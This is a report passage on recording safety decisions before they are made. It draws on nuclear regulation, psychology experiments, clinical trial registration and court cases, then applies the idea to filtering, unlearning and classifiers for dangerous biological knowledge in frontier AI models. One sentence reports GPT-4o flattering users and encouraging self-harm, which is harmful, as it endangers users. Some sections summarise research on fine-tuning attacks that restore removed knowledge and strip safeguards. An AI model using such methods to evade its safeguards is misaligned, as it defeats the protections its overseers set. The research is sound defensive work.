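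The best-known example is a set of three fish protections at Hinkley Point C, with a reported cost of more than $926m. *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) describes one of them, underwater speakers that should keep fish away from the cooling water intakes. Each year the speakers are expected to save fewer than one salmon, fewer than one sea trout, six river lampreys, 18 allis shad and between about 100 and 528 twaite shad.

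That cost covers all three protections and the fish numbers cover only the speakers, so dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful cost per fish. The requirement came from planning and environmental approvals, not from ALARP. Still, the case is relevant to safety because it suggests that once an approval includes a measure, removing it can be as hard as adding one would have been. The developer and the regulators therefore need to compare costs and benefits before they commit to a measure.

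The public objections have mostly been environmental. Carbonez reports concerns that faster approvals could damage ecosystems. ONR largely supports the reforms but insists that its safety standards will stay the same. ONR's chief inspector, Mike Finnerty, accepts in S&P Global's *'Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026) that regulators need to change how they work.

The Taskforce's criticism applies strongly to long documents written after a company has chosen its design, because defending a choice already made does not make anyone safer. It applies less to a short record made at the time, which takes little effort and can prevent later disputes about what the designers considered. ONR's concession on earlier choices also avoids the waste of redoing a completed design just to produce the paperwork.

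The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026 but is behind schedule in carrying them out. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of them by late September. Some clarifications, including how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. ONR has responded to the review with a policy on how its inspectors use relevant good practice.

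### Faster assessment of more finished designs

The regulators have also changed GDA itself. In May 2026, they set out plans to assess reactor designs within two years, excluding Step 1. ONR's *Nuclear regulators publish new frameworks to streamline reactor design assessment* (2026) presents the plans as a response to the government's direction. ONR had earlier indicated that Steps 2 and 3 would take three years, so the regulators want to cut that time by a third. For Rolls-Royce SMR, ONR expected Step 3 alone to take 29 months.

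Much of the saving is supposed to come from better preparation. ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations* explains that assessment goes fastest when the design is stable and the regulators receive all the documents at the start. The regulators are therefore tightening the entry criteria for Steps 2 and 3, and warn that significant design changes during an assessment will prolong it.

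This is sensible project management, but it makes retrospective justification more likely. A company that needs a stable design before it can enter will make more of its choices before GDA, when the looser rule applies. It will also have a new reason to resist improvements during the assessment, because a significant change could make it miss the two-year timetable. The regulators say none of this affects their standards, and a company must still make any reasonably practicable change. But the cost of delay is part of the cost of a change, so a stricter timetable could help a company argue that an improvement is disproportionate.

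The obvious remedy is to record the reasons before GDA starts. The regulators already offer voluntary early engagement, including advice and preliminary design reviews, which companies can now combine with Step 1. If a requesting party brought its main decision records to those meetings, inspectors would see the options while some were still open and have dated copies to compare with the requesting party's later narrative. Stricter entry criteria could also help if the full set of documents had to include decision records made at the time.

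The regulators also plan to rely more on reviews by their foreign counterparts. In September 2025, ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed to aim for design reviews within two years and to recognise each other's assessments, subject to checks that they meet national law. A foreign assessment can save a lot of work on questions such as whether a pipe will withstand a given pressure. It is less helpful for ALARP, because a regulator that checked only whether a design met a fixed standard has not established whether the company could reasonably have made it safer. ONR's guidance lists ALARP as one of the most likely differences between British requirements and a foreign safety case.

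Speed also depends on having enough people. In its September 2026 response to the government, the Environment Agency warned that finding enough nuclear expertise would be critical to carrying out both the reforms and its existing work. A short-staffed regulator with a deadline will probably find it easier to check whether a narrative is complete than to search twenty years of design files to find out whether it is true.

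Some companies now skip GDA and apply directly for a site licence. ONR will expect assurance broadly equivalent to GDA Step 2 for the licence, and will require information equivalent to Step 3 before it releases the hold point for nuclear safety-related construction. The standards are the same, but ONR may not examine the design in detail until the company has a site, a licence and a construction date. The regulators plan a single framework for all these routes by spring 2027.

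## Do reasons recorded in advance change decisions?

Nobody appears to have measured whether ALARP decision records make designs safer. The closest study is the oil and gas pilot that Stephens and Round described earlier. They looked at whether engineers adopted inherently safer features, not at accidents or the remaining risk.

It is also unclear whether the pilot's records affected the design. The engineers generally did not document safety issues as the procedure required. Instead, they asked the safety team informally or mentioned the issues in their own study reports. If the pilot did improve the design, well-timed conversations may have been the cause. The two comparison projects can't settle this, because the three projects differed in who took part as well as in timing. On one comparison project, the safety team reviewed decisions during the design work but did not involve the other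 engineers. On the other, nobody assessed ALARP until the end.

A proper test would compare many similar projects, some with records and some without. There are too few nuclear stations for that, and serious accidents are too rare to use as the outcome measure. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from psychology experiments, clinical trials and court cases.

### Explaining a choice before and after making it

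Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify one's views or actions to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

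Tetlock's explanation is that people want approval and prefer not to work hard for it. Someone who knows the audience's opinion and has no position yet can simply agree with it. If they don't know the audience's opinion, their safest preparation is to think through the objections different critics might raise. But someone who has already taken a position would look weak by abandoning it, so they put most of their effort into defending it. Tetlock calls this "defensive bolstering", which is very close to what this report calls retrospective justification.

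*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this explanation on 325 people, apparently students at the University of California. The subjects gave their opinions on racial quotas in admissions and hiring, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the death penalty. One group believed that their answers were anonymous. The other three groups expected to justify their opinions to another subject in a recorded conversation. One of these groups was told that the other subject was liberal, one that the other subject was conservative, and one was told nothing about the other subject's views.

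Half of the subjects spent five minutes writing down their thoughts on each issue and then marked their opinions on scales. The other half marked the scales first and wrote afterwards. The researchers scored the written thoughts for complexity. A subject who called the death penalty barbaric and said nothing more scored 1. One who felt torn between punishing terrible crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scored 3. Higher scores went to subjects who also worked out how the considerations related to each other.

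The results supported all three parts of the explanation. Subjects moved their opinions towards those of an audience whose views they knew. Their thinking was most complex when they did not know the audience's views and wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves. Subjects who had already committed themselves wrote simpler, more one-sided thoughts, especially if they expected to face someone.

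Before giving any opinion, subjects in both halves of the study learned whether they would have to explain themselves, so the halves differed only in when they wrote. If engineers behave in the same way, they have to write down the considerations before they choose, and knowing from the start that they will have to produce a record is not enough. A record started an hour after the decision would be too late, even though most definitions would count it as contemporaneous.

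The experiment can't show whether early writing leads to better choices, because the death penalty has no agreed right answer and complex reasoning can still end in a bad decision. The subjects who committed first may also have considered both sides but written down only one. In that case, writing early would give the reader a fuller account without changing the decision. However, Tetlock and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements paid more attention to late evidence and were less overconfident when predicting someone's behaviour, so there is some reason to think accuracy can improve too.

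It is unclear whether anyone has repeated this experiment. Aleksovska et al. (2019) found 266 accountability experiments published up to 2016, but these cover topics ranging from negotiation to auditing, so their number is little help in judging whether this result would hold up.

There is also some evidence that accountability works differently in workplaces than in laboratories. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found effects considerably different from those in the laboratory. Accountability did not always lead managers to emphasise the most accurate information, and it could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

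This is a difficulty for ALARP, because engineers usually know what their audience thinks. ONR publishes its preferences, and agreeing with a regulator that prefers safer designs may do no harm. But the project director is also an audience, and a much closer one. If everybody knows that the director wants fans in the waste store, Tetlock's explanation predicts that the team will come to favour fans before anyone has written anything. An independent reviewer whose questions the team cannot predict should help, provided the reviewer arrives before the team has a position. After that, the same questions may just lead the team to defend its position better.

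Managers with a lot to lose may be the most likely to persist with a failing decision. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which decision-makers chose whether to put more resources into a failing policy. They were most likely to do so when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. A demanding late review could therefore make a company more committed to its design.

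### What happened when heart trials had to declare their aims

Medicine offers evidence on the narrower question of whether declaring something in advance limits what people can claim later. A clinical trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can often find one that makes the treatment look good.

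Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 12 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of a falsely favourable result. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.975¹², or about 26%. Outcomes in real trials are related, so the true figure will differ, but it is still much higher than 2.5%. To avoid choosing whichever outcome looks favourable, researchers now record their main outcome in advance in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov. An engineering team that chooses its most important criterion after scoring the options can likewise pick one that favours the option it prefers. It can guard against this by recording the criterion before scoring.

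*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had.

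The drop is large, but many other things changed around the same time. Ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder to show that a new treatment added any benefit. NHLBI became more closely involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin also considered whether later trials faced tougher comparisons, but a similar share used a placebo in both periods (60% and 64%). They doubt that a shortage of promising new drugs explains the drop, since nearly all the trials tested previously studied treatments. They acknowledge that the sample is small and that their design can't show that registration caused the change.

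The outcomes that the trials measured also changed. Many earlier trials used intermediate measures, such as blood pressure or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. The table divides the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list by type of main outcome, though a few outcomes could go in either row.

| Main outcome | Trials showing benefit, published before 2000 | Trials showing benefit, published in 2000 or later |
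|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Intermediate measures | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| All trials | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

The success rate fell steeply even among trials that counted deaths and other serious events, so the change in outcomes cannot explain most of the drop.

A harder problem is that Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if its researchers had registered it before publication, which could be years after it started. Twelve of the 25 later trials were first funded before 1997, when Congress passed the law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, so their researchers can't have registered them at the outset. Some may have fixed their main outcome in an earlier protocol, but registration doesn't prove that the researchers in these twelve trials chose it before seeing any results.

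The best evidence that registration mattered comes from the other outcomes. Of the 25 registered trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the declared main outcome. If those researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one. This shows that earlier researchers would have had plenty of opportunity to switch outcomes, though it doesn't prove that they did.

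The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) covers 120 very large trials in various fields of medicine, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The comparison is rough because those trials differ from NHLBI's in many ways. Still, it would be a mistake to expect every field that adopts registration to see as large a fall as heart research did.

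At most, registration stopped researchers from presenting disappointing results as successes. It did not make any of the drugs work better. The equivalent benefit for ALARP would be fewer false claims that a company chose its design for safety. The design itself would improve only if the company looked harder at the alternatives because it knew it could not make such a claim later.

### What happened when nobody checked

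Making the original plan public does not ensure that anyone enforces it. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale et al., 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015, 67 in all, comparing each article with the pre-trial protocol or, if there was none, with the register entry. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and explain any changes.

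Authors departed from those guidelines in 58 of the 67 trials. They reported 76% of the planned main outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the authors declared the change, but authors declared only about 14% of their new outcomes.

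Not every discrepancy is an attempt to mislead. An author may run out of space or measure something useful that nobody had thought of at the start. Goldacre and colleagues deliberately did not speculate about motives, but they cite a 2015 review covering eight studies of how switching affected the published results. Switching favoured significant findings in half the trials.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. Some editors did not accept the rule their journals had endorsed. Those at the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they used their own judgement about which outcomes to report, and those at *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes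 was acceptable if it did not affect a trial's main results.

A company could keep excellent decision records and still give different reasons in its safety case, as long as nobody compares the two. Checking doesn't take very long. Goldacre and colleagues took between one and seven hours to check each trial's outcomes, and an inspector could compare a sample of important design decisions with the final safety case in a few days. Reactor decisions are more complicated than trial outcomes, though, and the inspector would have to judge whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

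The checker also needs the power to act on a mismatch. Goldacre and colleagues had the documents, the time and a clear rule, but they could only ask for a correction. ONR can withhold permission, but this helps only if its inspectors treat a changed reason as a problem rather than a matter of presentation.

Goldacre and colleagues followed their own advice by telling readers that they had added two measures to their study after it began. A company could likewise record a new reason for an old choice and say that it was added later.

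### A good memo with a false reason

American courts have long refused to let government agencies change their reasons for a decision after making it. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that an agency must clearly disclose its grounds for acting. A court then normally judges the decision on the explanation the agency gave at the time and the material it had before it. Under *Overton Park* (1971), judges may investigate what officials were really thinking only if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

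The U.S. Supreme Court case *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) shows how a false reason can get past optioneering and a contemporaneous decision record, and how someone can catch it. In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross issued a memo announcing that the 2020 census would ask about citizenship. According to the memo, the Department of Justice needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Ross considered three options that the Census Bureau had analysed and chose a fourth that combined two of them. He also discussed the main drawback, that some households might not respond.

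As a decision record, the memo was quite good. It had a date, a list of options, a reason and a discussion of the risks. Five of the nine justices found the choice reasonable and reasonably explained. But a different group of five, with only Chief Justice John Roberts in both, found that the reason appeared contrived.

Their evidence came from the working papers. After opponents sued, Ross added a second memo to the file, disclosing that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and had asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The opponents then argued that the file was incomplete, and the government agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. These pages showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and they gave no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His staff first tried to get a request from two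 other offices that have nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act. Commerce staff helped write the letter that the Department of Justice finally sent, and the Department of Justice then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

When assessing ALARP, a regulator should not rely on the signed record alone. The date on Ross's memo was genuine, but he had made up his mind long before. Someone could discover this only by reading the earlier drafts and messages, and only because the staff had kept them.

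The U.S. Supreme Court limited its ruling. It accepted that officials may arrive with firm preferences, ask their lawyers to support those preferences, and have political reasons they don't mention. It objected that the only stated reason did not explain the decision at all. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without banning the question. With little time left to try again, the government held the 2020 census without the question.

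Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere. In his view, opponents can easily allege bad motives, and courts could end up in endless disputes over internal documents. His objection has some force in safety law, because inspectors would waste time investigating every engineer's motives. But a false reason matters when it hides that the company never seriously considered a safer option.

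### An assessment that came after the contract

The problem in *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), a case in the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, was the order of events rather than the reason given, as in the census case. The Makah, a Native American tribe in Washington state, wanted to resume hunting grey whales after about 70 years. They asked the federal government to help them obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission.

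American law requires agencies to assess the environmental effects of their plans early enough for the assessment to influence the decision. The regulations specifically forbid using the assessment "to rationalize or justify decisions already made". The government followed this timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1996 | The government signs a contract to request a quota for the tribe |
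| June 1996 | It makes the request, then withdraws it for lack of votes |
| June 1997 | Opponents complain that there has been no environmental assessment |
| August 1997 | The government publishes a draft assessment |
| 13 October 1997 | It signs a second, similar contract |
| 17 October 1997 | It issues the final assessment, finding no significant impact |
| 18 October 1997 | The Commission's annual meeting begins |

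The judges held, by two to one, that the assessment came too late. The government had committed itself when it signed the first contract, and an unfavourable assessment could have forced it to break that commitment. The judges pointed out that the government could have avoided the problem by making its promise conditional on the assessment's result. A company that needs to reserve factory time for its fans early could similarly negotiate a right to cancel if the options study favours a stack.

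Judge Andrew Kleinfeld disagreed about when the commitment became final. The tribe could not kill a whale until the Commission approved a quota and officials issued regulations, so the government could still stop. He also thought it wasteful to produce 200 pages of expert analysis for a hunt that might never be possible, and compared it to booking a wedding hall before getting engaged. This is a good argument against a full assessment at the beginning, but a short record of the options and the main concerns would have taken very little work in March 1996.

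The Ninth Circuit wondered whether officials who had promised to support the hunt could be trusted to judge it fairly. It ordered a new assessment under conditions that would ensure objectivity, left the agencies to work out how, and required them to prove they had succeeded. The government approved the tribe's plans again, but in *Anderson v. Evans* the court found that the new assessment still left substantial questions unanswered. Although the second approval may have been honest, the episode suggests that ordering people to repeat an analysis does not restore the open mind they had before they committed themselves.

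### The English rule

English courts take a similar approach to late reasons, with some flexibility. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Mr Ermakov had moved to London from Greece and asked the council for emergency housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account, got no reply, and refused on the ground that he had made himself homeless intentionally. After he challenged the decision, a council officer swore that the real reason was that Mr Ermakov had accommodation available in Greece. The court would not let the council replace its original reason with the new one, and he was entitled to have the decision cancelled.

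The rule does allow an authority to clarify its reasons and, in exceptional cases, to correct or add to them. UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes a planning case in which a council approved 25 houses even though local policy allowed "no more than about 12". The council's written reasons wrongly treated the proposal as consistent with the policy. It later produced evidence that everyone on the committee had known about the limit. The first judge accepted this, but the Court of Appeal held that the official record should prevail.

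The evidence about the committee may well have been true. A strict rule will sometimes exclude honest explanations, and the judges accept this because they cannot reliably tell honest explanations from invented ones. In *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014), the court warned that a planning inspector who writes a witness statement after a challenge may fill gaps in the original decision letter with new answers.

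These rules apply to public bodies, including ONR when it decides whether to grant a permission. They do not directly cover a company with an ALARP duty. If a prosecutor claims that the company could have done more, an analysis done after the event may help to show whether that is true, and it would be odd to ignore good evidence that a measure would not have worked. A regulator could still borrow part of the *Ermakov* approach by accepting late evidence about whether a design is safe, but rejecting a late account of why the company chose it unless records from the time support that account.

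These cases show that a legal system can operate a rule against reasons given after the decision for decades, and that judges can sometimes detect violations. They don't measure whether such rules improve decisions. Officials who know the rule may think more carefully about what to decide, or may only take more care in writing up their reasons.

### Do people stop being candid?

The most serious objection to decision records is that people who expect to see their words in court will write defensively or not write at all. Kleinfeld argued in *Metcalf* that if judges punished any sign of a preference, agencies would push those signs "off the written record into the land of winks and nods". They could also choose authors who already shared their preference, so nobody would need to write it down.

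He offered no data, and good data would be hard to collect because conversations deliberately kept off the record leave nothing to count. The psychology experiments give the objection some support. People in the laboratory adjusted their opinions to suit an audience whose views they knew, and Brown's managers favoured acceptable information. Engineers who expect a lawyer to search the record for mistakes may likewise remove doubts from it and add justifications.

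The court cases give mixed evidence on whether the risk of a lawsuit makes officials guard their records. In *Metcalf*, the government gave the court 172 documents but blacked out parts of 17, and the opponents found more through a freedom of information request. The census file was also incomplete at first. Exposure to lawsuits therefore seems to affect what organisations hand over. But American officials had worked under the *Chenery* rule for more than 70 years, and they still produced 12,000 pages that a judge considered enough to show that the reason was false. In 1996, a whaling official emailed colleagues that the agencies had agreed to support the tribe, well before any assessment. People need to write to each other to get large projects done, and they often don't consider that a judge might read it. These cases may still make records look more candid than they usually are, because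 they leave out officials who kept everything off the record and so never lost in court.

A rule against supplying reasons later partly addresses the worry that companies will record nothing. Writing nothing is the safest policy when a company can fill any gap afterwards. Under the rule, an empty file leaves the company with no account of its choice, which is a serious handicap if it has a duty to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

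The same rule could make defensive writing worse, though. An engineer who can't add reasons later has a motive to include every possible reason now, which would produce another long document that nobody reads. To prevent this, the form could require the one or two reasons that decided the matter and the findings that would have changed the choice. The list of findings is much harder to pad, because each extra entry gives an inspector something to check.

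It would also help if regulators made clear that they will not punish engineers for admitting a preference. The judges in both American cases accepted that officials may have a favourite option from the start, and an engineer should be able to write "we expect to choose fans, because our factory makes them" without putting the project at risk. Such a statement would help the reviewer see where to look for bias. But permission to be honest may not be enough. Medical authors were free to change their outcomes if they disclosed the change, but they rarely disclosed it.

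Some lawyers would go further and keep early discussions confidential. American law has a "deliberative process privilege" that can shield internal advice, and the trial judge in *Metcalf* relied on it when he refused to make the government reveal the blacked-out passages. Confidentiality probably makes some people more candid, but it also removes the evidence that outsiders need. If the same privilege had kept the 12,000 pages from the judges in the census case, they would have had little beyond Ross's memos and the formal request. A regulator could compromise by letting its inspectors read the working papers but not other companies or the public. Engineers would still worry about the inspectors, who have the power to stop their project.

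Even a defensive record is useful if the company writes it early enough. A cautious engineer may leave out doubts and make the preferred option sound better than it is, but they still have to name the alternatives and commit to a reason before knowing how the project will turn out. If the safety case later gives a different reason, an inspector can ask what changed.

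## Which decisions in building a frontier model would need such a record?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The people building one make thousands of decisions and can undo most of them within days. A full decision record is worth the effort only when a choice affects safety and will later become hard or impossible to change.

### What closes at each stage

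A language model learns by predicting text. Its developer collects training data and chooses an architecture (the structure of the network) and a scale (the amount of text and the number of parameters). Parameters, also called weights, are the network's adjustable values. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, sets most of them. Later training turns the result into a useful assistant. Staff usually work with the model inside the company before releasing it.

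| Stage | Choice that affects safety | Cost of reversing it | When the alternative closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether to leave out dangerous material | Pretraining again from the start | When pretraining starts |
| Architecture | Whether to confine dangerous knowledge to a removable part | Pretraining again from the start | When pretraining starts |
| Scale | How capable a model to attempt | Money already committed to hardware | Gradually, as the company signs contracts and the run proceeds |
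| Pretraining | Whether to pause for safety tests or suppress some knowledge during the run | Repeating work from a saved copy | When the run ends |
| Later training | How to make the model refuse requests or forget facts | Repeating that stage | Open while the company controls the weights |
| Internal use | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards | Little, but nobody can undo harm already done | When the first users get access |
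| Release as a hosted service | Which users and safeguards to allow | Lost customers | Open, since the company can withdraw the model |
| Release of the weights | Whether anyone may download the model | Impossible to reverse | On publication |

The choice of architecture is easy to overlook because engineers usually make it for performance reasons. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an experimental architecture called GRAM, in which each kind of dangerous knowledge collects in its own group of neurons, any of which the developer can delete after training. With four groups, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. Anthropic and its partner AE Studio tested this on models of up to 5 billion parameters, but Anthropic has not used it in any production model. A company that has already pretrained an ordinary model can't get the same result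 by adding these groups later, because the knowledge is already spread through the network.

A model's scale affects the other choices. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, say it is unclear whether larger models, which may learn more from each example, need more extensive data filtering. If a company chooses a filter and then decides to build a bigger model, it should reconsider the filter.

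The decision to allow internal use needs a record because safeguards may not cover everyone with early or special access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking software did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people had access to. Anthropic could switch the software on once it noticed, but could not take back any answers people had already received.

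Publishing the weights is the clearest irreversible step. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it has published that model's weights and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the model at over 3 million a month.

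Some companies host a model for users before they release its weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Those eleven days could serve as a hold point, but only if the company was prepared to cancel the release of the weights. Publicly promising a date makes cancelling harder, as it does for the opening of a nuclear plant.

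### An options study on dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose a company is about to pretrain a model and wants to limit the help it could give someone making a biological weapon. The team states the problem as a function, which is to minimize that help while keeping the model useful to biologists. It considers filtering the pretraining data, removing the knowledge after pretraining, screening prompts and responses, restricting access, and combinations of these.

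**Filtering the data.** In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They first searched every document for terms connected with biological threats, and more than 90% of documents passed. In the stricter version, they removed all the flagged documents. In a gentler version, a classifier (a small model that sorts text into categories) reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase of training and kept the harmless ones.

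The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The percentage should be lower for a larger model trained on the same text, because a model with more parameters takes more computing to train, while filtering takes the same amount. The estimate does not include staff time or any useful biology text that the filter removes by mistake.

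The filtered models scored at about chance on one version of a test of threat-related biology, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of performance in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, which means further training on a chosen set of texts. After 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still did worse than an unfiltered one. Attackers could usually undo earlier safeguards, which were added after pretraining, within several hundred steps.

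An attacker could keep fine-tuning, though. The attacks took about 17 hours on two processors, and a few thousand more steps would take little extra computing. O'Brien and colleagues expected good training text to be the main obstacle, since the test questions and documents they borrowed had cost over $200,000 to produce. Filtering also did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a web search. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied documents, all the defences failed.

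*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) both supports and qualifies these findings. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. It compared removing whole documents with hiding only the medical words inside them. At the largest size, a model trained with the words hidden was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

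Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine and added another option. They removed medical documents and then, every 50 steps of pretraining, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, about 1 billion parameters |
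|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Hiding medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning afterwards | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

The 0.10 million tokens for document filtering can't be compared directly with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two teams measured different things and O'Brien and colleagues used larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's figure is based on how well a model predicts medical articles, which can improve partly because the model picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about facts. When Glarou and Jaggi tested medical questions, suppression kept an advantage over document filtering to the end of a longer attack, though by then suppression was no better than hiding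 words. An options study that quoted only one of the two token figures could make filtering look nearly useless or very strong.

Narrow filters may also have only modest effects. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of a medium-sized Anthropic model. The model's accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found OpenAI's filtering ineffective for gpt-oss.

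O'Brien, one of the filtering researchers, has since written in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) that filtering alone is not enough for published weights, and he worries that *Deep Ignorance* was too optimistic. A footnote in that paper had argued that models with search tools would add little, because people could use the same tools themselves. By autumn 2026, AI agents were helping O'Brien a great deal with experiments he already knew how to code, and he considered the footnote a mistake. Because the assumption was in writing, about a year later he could identify exactly what had failed.

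The company can also try to remove the knowledge from a finished model, which is usually called unlearning. But in the table above, unlearning made a filtered model only very slightly more resistant. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues found that it quickly stopped working after ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, so a customer could remove the safeguard by accident. Unlike filtering, it made models worse at using dangerous information supplied by the user. Combining circuit breaking with filtering worked better than using either alone.

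A hosted service can use classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers. Leike, Kaplan and Perez (2025) and their colleagues at Anthropic had people attack an early version of these classifiers for an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody found a single technique that got the model to answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is encouraging, but screening only works where the company runs it, as the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms showed, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the classifiers.

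The company can limit a capability to users it has checked. Under its 2025 safeguards plan, Anthropic lets some users work with models without its blocking classifiers. A company that filters its training data can also give trusted users more access, even though the filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the company can give these users a searchable database of the missing material. This is cheaper than training a second frontier model for trusted biologists, which would be prohibitively expensive.

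Suppose the company plans only a hosted service and will use screening and access checks in any case. Pretraining will cost £200m. Filtering would cost £8m, including £2m for computing and testing and £6m in lost sales to biologists. The team estimates that the filter would prevent £4m of harm. If the company published the weights, the other safeguards would no longer work and the filter would prevent £40m of harm. The team applies a test like ALARP with a disproportion factor of 10. All these figures are invented.

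| | Hosted service only | Weights published |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that filtering prevents | £4m | £40m |
| Most the company must spend | £40m | £400m |
| Filter before pretraining (£8m) | Required | Required |
| Pretrain again with a filter (£208m) | Excused | Required, unless the company keeps the weights private |

The team therefore recommends combining a filter with screening and restricted access. It rejects unlearning as a substitute because fine-tuning undoes it too easily. It also rejects suppression during pretraining and removable modules because nobody has publicly tested them at the planned scale. In the record, the company should commit to reopening the decision if it makes the model larger or considers publishing the weights. Censors could also use the same filtering methods, as *Position* (2026) warns, so the record should describe the removed material in enough detail for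 a reviewer to check.

The estimates of harm are by far the weakest part, because there is no long history of accidents to calculate them from. If the £4m estimate were £0.5m, the limit would be £5m and the company could refuse the filter even before pretraining. A reviewer should see how and when the team arrived at its figure.

### What the company could say after pretraining

If the company skips this study and pretrains on unfiltered text, it has fewer options.

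| Option | After pretraining, while the company controls the weights | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the data | Only by training a new model | Too late for the published model |
| Suppress during pretraining | Only by training a new model | Too late for the published model |
| Remove the knowledge afterwards | Open | Earlier copies remain in use |
| Screen inputs and outputs | Open | Users can switch it off |
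| Restrict access | Open | Closed |

As a middle route, the company can apply unlearning to the model and then train a new one to imitate it. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 study in which the new model matched one trained only on harmless data, but this route still requires training a model from scratch.

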